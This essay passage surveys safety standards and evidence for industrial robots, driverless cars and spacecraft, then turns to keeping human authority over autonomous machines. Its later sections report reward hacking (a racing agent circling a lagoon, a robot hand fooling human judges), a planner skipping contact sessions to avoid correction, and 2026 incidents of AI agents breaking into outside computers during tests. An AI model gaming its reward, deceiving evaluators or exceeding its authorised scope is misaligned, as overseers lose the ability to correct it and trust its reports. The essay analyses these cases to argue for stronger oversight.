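ISO 10218 has two parts because a robot arm is an incomplete machine. The same arm is much more dangerous holding a knife than holding a sponge. Part 1 covers how the manufacturer should design the arm, reduce its risks and inform buyers. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. The Robot Report notes that Part 2 emphasizes risk assessment.

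According to the US standards body ANSI, the main changes to Part 1 in the 2025 revision include two robot classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and a test for the greatest force a Class I arm can exert. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements and brings in rules for arms that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document.

One way to share a workspace is to make the arm stop before a person can reach it. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s towards a worker who is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s. The sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In those 0.4 seconds the worker covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres while braking. The system must therefore react when the worker is at least

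0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres away,

plus allowances for an outstretched arm and sensor error. The calculation resembles the one for docking, except that a space station does not walk towards the spacecraft.

ISO 13482 covers service robots, which often work near people who have no training and may be frail. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as those that carry people or help them walk. It addresses physical contact, loss of balance, navigation errors and wrong autonomous decisions. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as a final draft, which will extend the standard to professional and commercial service robots.

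### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers industrial arms and many service robots, but not ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes the main changes. An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and the machine must stay within set limits however that behaviour develops. Manufacturers must also make sure a cyberattack can't create a hazardous situation.

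Gowling WLG, a law firm, interprets the assessment rule as covering any machine learning used for safety. A manufacturer might argue that a network whose weights no longer change after training is not "self-evolving". Under that interpretation, the rule would not cover networks like those on Astrobee and InnoCube, which were trained entirely on the ground, even though fixed weights do not make a network's mistakes any easier to predict.

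The EU has already amended the regulation, with effect from 27 July 2026. Originally, machines with high-risk AI safety components would also have had to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act directly. The European Commission must now write those requirements, which include rules on training data and human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, gives 2 August 2028 as the date from which the new rules must apply. They will cover AI only where it affects safety and the machine belongs to a category that may need outside assessment. A network that stops a robot when someone steps in front of it could be covered, but one that only shortens the robot's route would not be.

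Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that AI safety components will have no equivalent AI-specific rules until then. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. The objection still has some force, because a general duty to make a forklift's emergency brake safe does not specify which training data an inspector should ask for.

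A second amendment, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), mainly changes paperwork. The text, which negotiators agreed in June 2026, would move declarations of conformity online and let the Commission set technical specifications where suitable standards are missing.

### Three standards for driverless cars

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone. Controllability measures how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. A total of 10 puts the hazard in grade D, the strictest, and a total of 7 puts it in grade A. Steering that could jam at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A fault that is just as severe and hard to control, but dangerous only in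 a rare situation with an exposure of 2, scores 8, which is grade B.

In an ordinary car, engineers can often give a hazard a lower score because an alert driver could correct the problem. They can't count on a driver's help in a driverless car, just as spacecraft engineers can't count on help from the ground when signals take too long to arrive. European space standards have no exposure score, which makes sense for a lander because it is certain to face its most dangerous situation once.

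ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that mistook a white truck for a cloud. Under the standard, engineers identify situations that the design handles badly, improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then search for dangerous situations they had not thought of. The standard would suit landers well, since Hakuto-R crashed even though its altimeter and filter both worked as designed.

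UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case (the vehicle industry's usual name for an assurance case) for the whole autonomous vehicle, whereas AMLAS covers a learned component. UL 4600 lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't require a set number of test miles. Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in service. For example, if the case assumes that the car detects cyclists at 50 metres, engineers should keep checking that distance on the road. US federal law does not require companies to follow any of these three standards.

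### What a fleet can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest published record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from the company, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than for human drivers on similar roads (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

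Waymo reports that its fleet had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules made driverless companies report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers often don't report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The study is a preprint and its central judgement is subjective, but Waymo's own research also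 found a lower rate.

The independent study also found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven ones. This is some evidence that they don't often brake without good reason, since other drivers should run into them more often if they did.

No rover can drive far enough to provide this kind of evidence. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly ten million times as far as Perseverance, which has covered 45 kilometres without a disabling accident. If every kilometre carries the same risk, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that such accidents happen to Perseverance less than once every 15 kilometres.

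### What the mileage leaves out

Even this record provides less evidence about deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, which included about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Human drivers at the average US rate would more likely than not cover that distance without a death. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven farther than that, but its published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and the national average includes fast rural roads, while Waymo's record comes from city streets.

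Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have fewer people in them to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. In a subset of crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. That part of the reduction in injuries is still a benefit, but it does not come from better driving.

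Some critics suspect that the human average is too low a standard because it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Researchers can't fully settle the point about drunk drivers because nobody has good figures for the miles that sober drivers cover. The age of the cars matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars.

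A fleet's record also depends on where it drives. In Waymo's figures, the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's overall crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. None of the cities has much snow. The result also does not apply to Waymo's competitors, most of which publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

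Averages can also hide a specific fault. US accident investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. If Waymo's software handled school zones badly, its overall rate could still look excellent. The total mileage also combines many versions of the software, and the newest has driven only some of those miles.

Fleet data cannot justify the first driverless trip because it is collected only once driverless trips begin. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then checks that decision against crash data. Like rover developers, developers of a driverless car must first judge it safe without a record of it operating on its own, although they can test it on the real roads with a person ready to take over.

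### What each field could borrow

Hazard analysis transfers easily to space, because its basic questions are the same for a robot arm and a lander. Independent monitors also transfer easily, provided that they stay switched on. In 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car was in a fatal crash. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on a test driver to intervene, but the driver was looking at a phone. Volvo's later simulations suggested that its braking system would usually have prevented the collision.

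Assurance cases also apply to space systems, and space teams could adopt UL 4600's practice of checking assumptions during operation. For example, Perseverance's planner depends on predictions of how long motors take to warm up. Engineers could set a limit for the prediction error and review the assurance case whenever the error exceeds it.

Large satellite constellations could also use fleet statistics. If 1,000 identical satellites each operate for a year without a particular type of failure, the rule of three puts the rate of that failure below 0.3% per satellite per year, as long as no shared software update makes them fail together.

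Collecting such evidence would require satellite operators to report problems consistently. US driverless-car companies must report crashes to the federal government, but satellite operators have no comparable duty to report faults in onboard autonomy. To analyze the car data, Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable, and they could calculate rates only for Waymo. A space database should therefore have fixed fields for faults, operating hours and software versions.

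Car companies could learn from how space engineers plan for lost contact. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The company said its cars could treat such lights as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the surge of requests caused delays. Driverless fleets could have a rule similar to the European rule on how long a spacecraft can work without contact. It could specify how many cars may need help at once, and what each should do if nobody answers.

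### When weaker proof is enough

The flight record of Perseverance's planner shows only that the chance of a serious fault is below about 0.8% per plan. With the same limit per trip, a driverless taxi service making 100,000 trips a day could have up to 800 serious failures daily. Weaker evidence is acceptable on Mars because a bad plan usually just reduces the amount of science the rover does and cannot hurt anyone.

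A rover poses little risk to people, but some of its functions still need strong evidence of safety. A car company that loses one vehicle can correct the software and protect the rest of its fleet, whereas NASA spent more than $2 billion on Perseverance and has no spare on Mars. Engineers can reasonably accept limited statistical evidence for functions whose mistakes they can reverse, such as scheduling observations. For landing or driving on a steep slope, they need to put more effort into rehearsals, independent sensors and safety margins, because they can't learn from a series of accidents.

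The argument for accepting weaker proof of safety no longer applies when people are nearby. A rover carrying cargo beside astronauts at a Moon base could crush someone just as a warehouse robot could, and even a minor collision might be fatal if it tore a spacesuit. The rover's designers should demand at least as much evidence of safety as they would for a service robot in a hospital, even if the rover had already worked alone for years.

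## Keeping human authority over a distant machine

Controllers of a Mars rover learn that it has misbehaved minutes or hours later, so they can't stop it immediately, as a worker can stop a warehouse robot by pressing a button. They have to establish most of their authority before the rover acts. AI researchers study this problem as alignment, which concerns whether a machine does what its operators intended and whether they can correct it when it does not.

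### From commands to goals

A command sequence lists actions, such as driving 20 metres, turning the camera left and taking three pictures. If the result is useless, the operators can find their mistake by reading the sequence. A goal such as "maximise science return" lets the software choose the actions, which helps when the ground team can't foresee the conditions. But no program can measure science return directly, because nobody knows in advance which pictures will matter to geologists, so programmers have to substitute something countable, such as the number of pictures.

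Suppose a rover has four hours for science, and its software earns one point for every sharp picture. A picture of the sand in front of it takes two minutes. An outcrop the geologists want to see is two hours' drive away, and each detailed picture there takes 12 minutes. The geologists value each outcrop picture at 10, the first sand picture at 1, and the other sand pictures at 0.

| Choice | Pictures | Software's score | Value to the geologists |
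|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and photograph sand | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| Drive to the outcrop | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The software stays where it is. A runtime monitor would have no reason to intervene, because photographing sand is perfectly safe.

Raising the reward for an outcrop picture to 15 points makes the drive worth 150, so the software prefers it. But ten pictures of the same rock also earn 150. The programmers could halve the reward for each further picture of the same rock, which would limit any one rock to 30 points. The total would then depend on what counts as a different rock, and a neural network making that judgement might count ten views of one rock as ten rocks. Each correction closes one loophole but makes the reward depend more on another definition, and a more powerful search is more likely to find the remaining loopholes.

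Developers have documented many such cases in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for the Astrobee and InnoCube controllers. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't. This is a concern for rover operators, who also rely on pictures to judge what their machine has done.

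Penalties have a similar weakness. InnoCube's training penalty discouraged fast turns but did not forbid them. If a faster turn had earned more points than the penalty deducted, training would have favoured it. Anything that must never happen therefore needs a limit outside the score, such as the rotation limit InnoCube used in flight.

### What Perseverance's operators delegate

Perseverance's planner avoids most of this problem because it only schedules activities people supply. Operators must turn their intentions into limits the planner can apply. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, remark that operators already know what they want and that the trick is to get them to say so at the start. For instance, a scientist may want a picture at 11:00 because of the light on a cliff. If the plan file permits any time before 15:00, the planner can't account for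 the light.

The planner does not look for the best possible schedule. Hazelrig and colleagues tell operators to expect activities to start as early as the plan allows about nine times out of ten, even when a later start would use less energy. They would rather help operators choose better time windows on the ground than leave them guessing what the rover will do. The early starts waste some energy, but they make the planner easier to direct because an operator who wants a later start can move the window.

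Before sending a plan, the team previews it with a ground version of the flight software. One plan can unfold in many ways, so the preview covers a range of outcomes, which Hazelrig and colleagues call "simulate the multiverse". People then approve the plan and send it, knowing that the preview only approximates the possible days. The ground's power model is cautious and leaves out optional activities, which often run on Mars even though the model would have predicted too little energy for them. Operators can accept this because the planner checks the energy again on board, and a wrong guess usually means one skipped observation.

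NASA was slow to give rovers authority over their own activities. In 2007, engineers proposed two autonomous programs for Spirit and Opportunity: AEGIS, which chooses targets for observation, and an onboard scheduler. Only AEGIS was approved. Curiosity's designers also considered a scheduler but left it out. Even on Perseverance, some people thought rock sampling was too complex and risky for the planner ever to handle. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the rover first collected a sample under the planner one week after the planner entered regular use. The energy saved on drilling days was a good reason to use the planner for sampling, but the change also shows how quickly a useful function can be extended beyond its original limits.

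Operators also need telemetry that explains the rover's choices. A message such as "Observation skipped because the battery would have fallen to 38%, below the 40% limit" lets them work out whether the plan, the forecast or the limit was wrong, which "Observation skipped" alone would not. A planner that works by checking limits can record which limit determined its decision, but a neural network has no comparable step to record. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but researchers have found that such explanations sometimes omit what influenced the answer. For learned components, engineers should therefore record the inputs, the output and any action by the monitor, so that they can rerun the decision on the ground.

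### When an answer comes late

The simplest way to veto an activity is to remove it from the plan before sending the plan. A veto sent after that has to arrive before the machine acts. Suppose a rover proposes a drive down a steep slope and waits for an answer. If the signal takes 20 minutes each way and people need 30 minutes to review the proposal, the answer arrives at least 70 minutes after the rover sends the proposal. Waiting for an orbiter to relay the messages could add hours.

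Designers also have to decide what the rover does when it requests approval and receives no answer. If its radio fails, a rover that treats silence as consent will carry out everything it proposes, while one that treats silence as refusal will stop all work. It seems reasonable to let the rover take a photograph without an answer, but not start a drive that it may be unable to reverse. Neither rule works during a landing, so people exercise their authority by setting limits beforehand and deciding whether to begin.

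A planner should not control the channel through which people correct it. Many spacecraft have to turn their main antenna away from Earth to point an instrument. If the planner is scored on observations but not on contact, it will score better by skipping contact sessions, which take time away from observations. It would do this even without a goal of resisting correction. Engineers can prevent this by making contact times fixed constraints and by putting the commands that switch the planner off in software it cannot change.

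### Command-loss timers

If contact fails anyway, most deep-space probes rely on a command-loss timer. The timer counts down, often for several days, and every valid command resets it. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft treats the silence as a possible fault in its own radio or pointing. A typical response has four steps:

1. Stop the planned activities and enter safe mode.
2. Point an antenna towards Earth, or switch to one with a wider beam.
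3. Change to the spare receiver and wait for a command.
4. Try other combinations of antennas and receivers until a command arrives.

The timer has to run longer than any planned silence. If the Sun interrupts communication for 14 days, a seven-day timer would expire halfway through and trigger an unnecessary search for contact, so operators lengthen it beforehand. But a longer timer also delays the response to a real fault, which may drain the battery before the timer expires.

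Voyager 2 showed both the value and the risk of such a timer in April 1978. Controllers busy with a problem on Voyager 1 failed to send Voyager 2 a routine command. The timer expired and switched the probe to its spare receiver, which had a fault that stopped it from following changes in the signal's frequency. After the probe switched back, the main receiver failed completely. A week later, the timer selected the spare again, and engineers learned to adjust their transmissions to suit it. The probe used that receiver as it visited four planets.

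Operators can also cut themselves off with a valid command. In July 2023, controllers mistakenly sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was due to realign itself in October, but controllers reached it in August with an especially strong signal. Authentication could not have prevented the mistake, because the command was genuine.

### A satellite that will take no commands

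AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans a mission without any such correction. Wall (2026), in *'Without a single command from the ground'*, reports that the company's Autonomy-1 satellite is due to launch in 2027 and complete its mission without receiving any commands after it separates from the rocket. Speroni (2026), in *AstroForge presenta Autonomy-1*, adds that the satellite will fly on Stoke Space's Nova rocket and carry COMPASS, a NASA Goddard instrument for studying the Sun's influence on space.

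Software called Solo will make the decisions. A company statement in N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027* describes Solo as a model that runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which follows fixed, physics-based rules. Solo monitors the satellite's condition over time, detects abnormal behaviour, chooses a response and coordinates the systems that carry it out. These tasks make up much of a human flight controller's job and are far broader than turning InnoCube. The statement does not specify how AstroForge trained Solo or which commands Solo may issue.

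AstroForge describes communication with the satellite as one-way, with telemetry and scientific data coming down. Speroni says engineers will be able to follow Solo's decisions but will not intervene. These statements do not settle whether the satellite will carry a command receiver, because AstroForge could include one and choose not to use it. N+ writes that the spacecraft will be unable to receive instructions, but N+ confuses the satellite with its rocket in the same article, so the report is weak evidence about the satellite's hardware. The AstroForge statements quoted in these reports do not confirm the point.

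AstroForge plans to try Solo first in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram asteroid probe described in the company's *We Built the Spacecraft*. DeepSpace-2 has not yet flown. It is to share a launch with Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar lander, and Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reported in October that IM-3 had slipped into 2027. Intuitive Machines now aims for March or April, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook*. N+ also gives early 2027 for Autonomy-1, so Solo could take control of that spacecraft before it has finished, or even begun, its shadow flight on DeepSpace-2.

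### What the loss of Odin supports

AstroForge has practical reasons to want spacecraft that need less help from the ground. Its Odin probe launched in February 2025, and Spaceflight Now's *NASA’s Lunar Trailblazer, AstroForge’s Odin face post-deployment challenges* (2025) reported communication problems two days later. The company never established lasting contact. *Odin't*, Snowden's account for AstroForge, attributes much of the trouble to problems on the ground. The main station, in Australia, had technical problems during the best hours for contact, another station transmitted with the wrong polarisation, and a third had incorrect pointing coordinates. An amateur in Germany picked up the first signal.

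Odin also had weaknesses that AstroForge knew about before launch. Its radio amplifier did not switch on by default, and its battery would last only about two and a half hours if the solar panels stayed closed. The company's leading theory is that the panels did not open fully. A few fixed rules in the onboard software might have been enough to switch on the amplifier and keep trying to open the panels, though no software can open a jammed panel. The first lesson AstroForge drew was to make future spacecraft transmit a beacon automatically at startup.

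Commands also helped the mission. Snowden writes that the team at one point commanded Odin to turn on its amplifier and established two-way communication. Odin's loss is therefore a good argument for building spacecraft that can survive without commands, but it gives little reason to stop them from accepting commands.

The argument from cost has the same limit. Staffing one control-room position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays are included. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, more than a fifth of the roughly $3.5 million that Odin cost to build. Missions also compete for time on the few dishes large enough for deep space. Autonomy could save a great deal for a fleet of small probes, but most of the saving comes from not needing routine commands. An emergency receiver and a few engineers on call would cost much less than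 a permanent control room.

AstroForge could show that a success did not depend on hidden help by publishing its transmission records, even if the satellite carried an unused receiver. This would work as well as a ban on commands, which the company might defend as making the test cleaner. Leaving out the receiver would prevent anyone from hijacking the satellite by radio, but security engineers would weigh that advantage against permanent loss of control.

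That loss could be serious because the faults that most need correction are often ones nobody foresaw. Commands from the ground saved Starliner after its clock error and restored Voyager 1's science data. DART, which also could not receive commands, is the closest precedent for Autonomy-1.

Boeing (2026) describes a more cautious design, so far only a prototype. Its onboard AI would detect unusual behaviour, run checks and suggest fixes. Under clear safety rules, it could also take limited, tested actions before contacting the ground. The spacecraft could then handle an urgent fault alone, and people could still reverse the decision later.

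### Limits that do not depend on Solo

Without commands from the ground, any protection against Solo's mistakes has to be in place at launch. AstroForge's fixed flight software could reject dangerous requests from Solo, as long as Solo cannot alter it. A separate monitor with its own sensors would give stronger protection, for the reasons DART's collision showed. A satellite without thrusters in a low orbit poses little danger to others, whatever Solo does. If it had thrusters or a higher orbit, other operators would have good reason to object to a satellite that nobody can correct.

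Radio law may impose another limit. The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations require space stations to have a device that lets the ground stop their transmissions immediately by radio command. If regulators apply that rule to Autonomy-1 without an exception, the satellite will need a receiver, even if AstroForge never intends to use it. A receiver that could only silence the transmitter would protect other radio users but would not let anyone correct Solo.

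The US government can also review the satellite before launch, but such reviews do not normally examine how onboard software makes decisions. NASA could set conditions for having its instrument on board, though it is mainly interested in getting the data. Much therefore depends on AstroForge's own judgement. The company could strengthen its case by publishing Solo's permitted commands, the limits Solo cannot change, and the shadow-mode results the company would require before launching Autonomy-1.

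### Narrow controllers and general-purpose agents

People use "AI" for systems with very different capabilities. A narrow controller, such as the neural network AFRL (2026) used to steer a small satellite's orientation, can make a bad turn, but it cannot do an unrelated task.

A general-purpose agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can combine these tools in ways nobody listed in advance. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's incidents resulted partly from misconfigured tests and partly from the agents' choices. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI incident and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Their behaviour resembles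 that of the boat in the lagoon, except that the agents could act on real computers.

These incidents are strong evidence that written instructions alone do not keep a capable agent within its authorised scope, but they are poor evidence about a fixed flight controller such as InnoCube's. InnoCube's network can only produce torque commands for three reaction wheels. Its weights do not change in flight, and it cannot open a network connection or write a program. Its designers may still have given it a bad goal, but any resulting harm has to come through those wheels, so engineers can study that harm and limit the rate of turn.

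Solo probably lies between these extremes. If it selects from a short list of tested responses, it is closer to conventional fault protection. If it can compose new command sequences or change the software it runs on, the incidents of 2026 are much more relevant, because AstroForge would have to restrict actions it could not list beforehand.

For now, scope violations, in which an agent exceeds its instructions, are a more immediate concern in control centres than on spacecraft. An agent that helps operators write commands may run on a computer that can also send them. If the agent sent a command without approval, the command would be properly authenticated, and the spacecraft could not distinguish it from one a person had approved. Operators can prevent this by denying the agent access to both the transmitter and the authentication keys and having a person release each command from a separate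 system.
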